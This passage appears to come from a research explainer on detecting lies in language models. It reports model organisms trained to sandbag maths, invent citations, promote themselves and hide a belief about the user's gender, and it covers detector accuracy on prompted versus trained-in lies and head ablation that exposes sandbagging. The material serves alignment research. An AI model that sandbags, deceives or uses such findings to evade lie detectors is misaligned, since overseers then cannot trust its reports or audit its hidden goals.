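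This gave 13 organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, built on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some believed they knew the user's gender, some deliberately failed maths questions in English, and others invented citations or promoted themselves. The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

Training had also shaped the reasoning, so the new tasks tested whether it was just another learned output. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other, and the maths organisms reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths questions.

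### Prompted lies and trained-in lies

The four detectors were a judge that read the model's reasoning and answer, the standard probe trained on paired instructions, the "Did you lie?" probe, and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie. The classifier detects lies from a shift in how strongly the model favours "yes".

Across models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's accuracy on prompted lies and the model's score on a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. Three of them did much worse on lies that came from training:

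| Median score | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paired-instruction probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, which was set using ordinary requests, was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had found a different threshold problem in earlier work, when they rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The released code didn't set the threshold as the paper described, and correcting this lowered the share of role-played lies the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

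To find out why performance had dropped, the researchers used the original gender prompts to make a Qwen model tell the same lie without fine-tuning. The paired-instruction probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they couldn't handle this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its earlier drop.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors are far from supporting confident claims about belief, such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". It still seems plausible that detectors will be a useful part of a wider audit. The team tested only trained-in lies that resemble prompted ones, since every model organism learned from answers to a prompt. Lies that arise in other ways could be harder or easier to detect.

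### How the checks compare with consciousness research

Prompted lies provide known labels for training lie detectors, much as people who can report their experience do for the perturbational index. A researcher can confirm that a model knows an answer by asking under a neutral prompt, train a detector on lies about that answer, and then apply it to lies where the model's belief is harder to establish. The perturbational index worked well on minimally conscious patients, the nearest group with some outside evidence of awareness, but most lie detectors failed the equivalent test on models.

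The comparison is also imperfect because someone woken from sleep usually has no reason to lie about whether they were dreaming, while a model that is hiding a goal has a reason to lie about it. The model's reports are therefore least useful in the cases where a detector is most needed.

Tasks that use a belief indirectly, such as the French translation, are closer to command-following. Success on either kind of test can reveal consciousness in a silent patient or a belief that a model denies, but failure doesn't show that the consciousness or belief is absent. Both kinds of test also favour easy cases. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so they can build only model organisms whose lies someone can already detect in some setting. Similarly, brain researchers have confirmed examples only of patients who can do the task.

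But patients produce their brain activity without training, whereas Cooney and colleagues trained their models to write down the belief. We can therefore infer little about models that don't write such things down from the high score of the judge that read the reasoning. A correct translation also shows that the model used the belief while translating, not that it was aware of the belief while denying it. The same doubt applies to patients, because their awareness can come and go between tests.

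The complexity of a brain's response to the magnetic pulse indicates whether the brain can support consciousness at all, but the pulse isn't aimed at any particular thought. A similar index, computed by intervening on a language model's activations, would not show whether the model believes the user is a woman. To test that, researchers would have to change activations linked to the belief, and they might create the belief instead of revealing it. Cooney and colleagues similarly warn that writing part of a model's reply for it can change what the model believes if that part contains some of the answer.

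Removing part of a model carries less of this risk than adding something to it. When Niyigaba and colleagues switched off selected attention heads, a sandbagging model's accuracy rose sharply. Switching off heads is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so it must have been able to work them out already. That is good evidence of hidden knowledge, much as command-following is of hidden awareness. But researchers cannot yet calibrate such a test as Casarotto and colleagues did with people, because no benchmark group of models with known beliefs exists.
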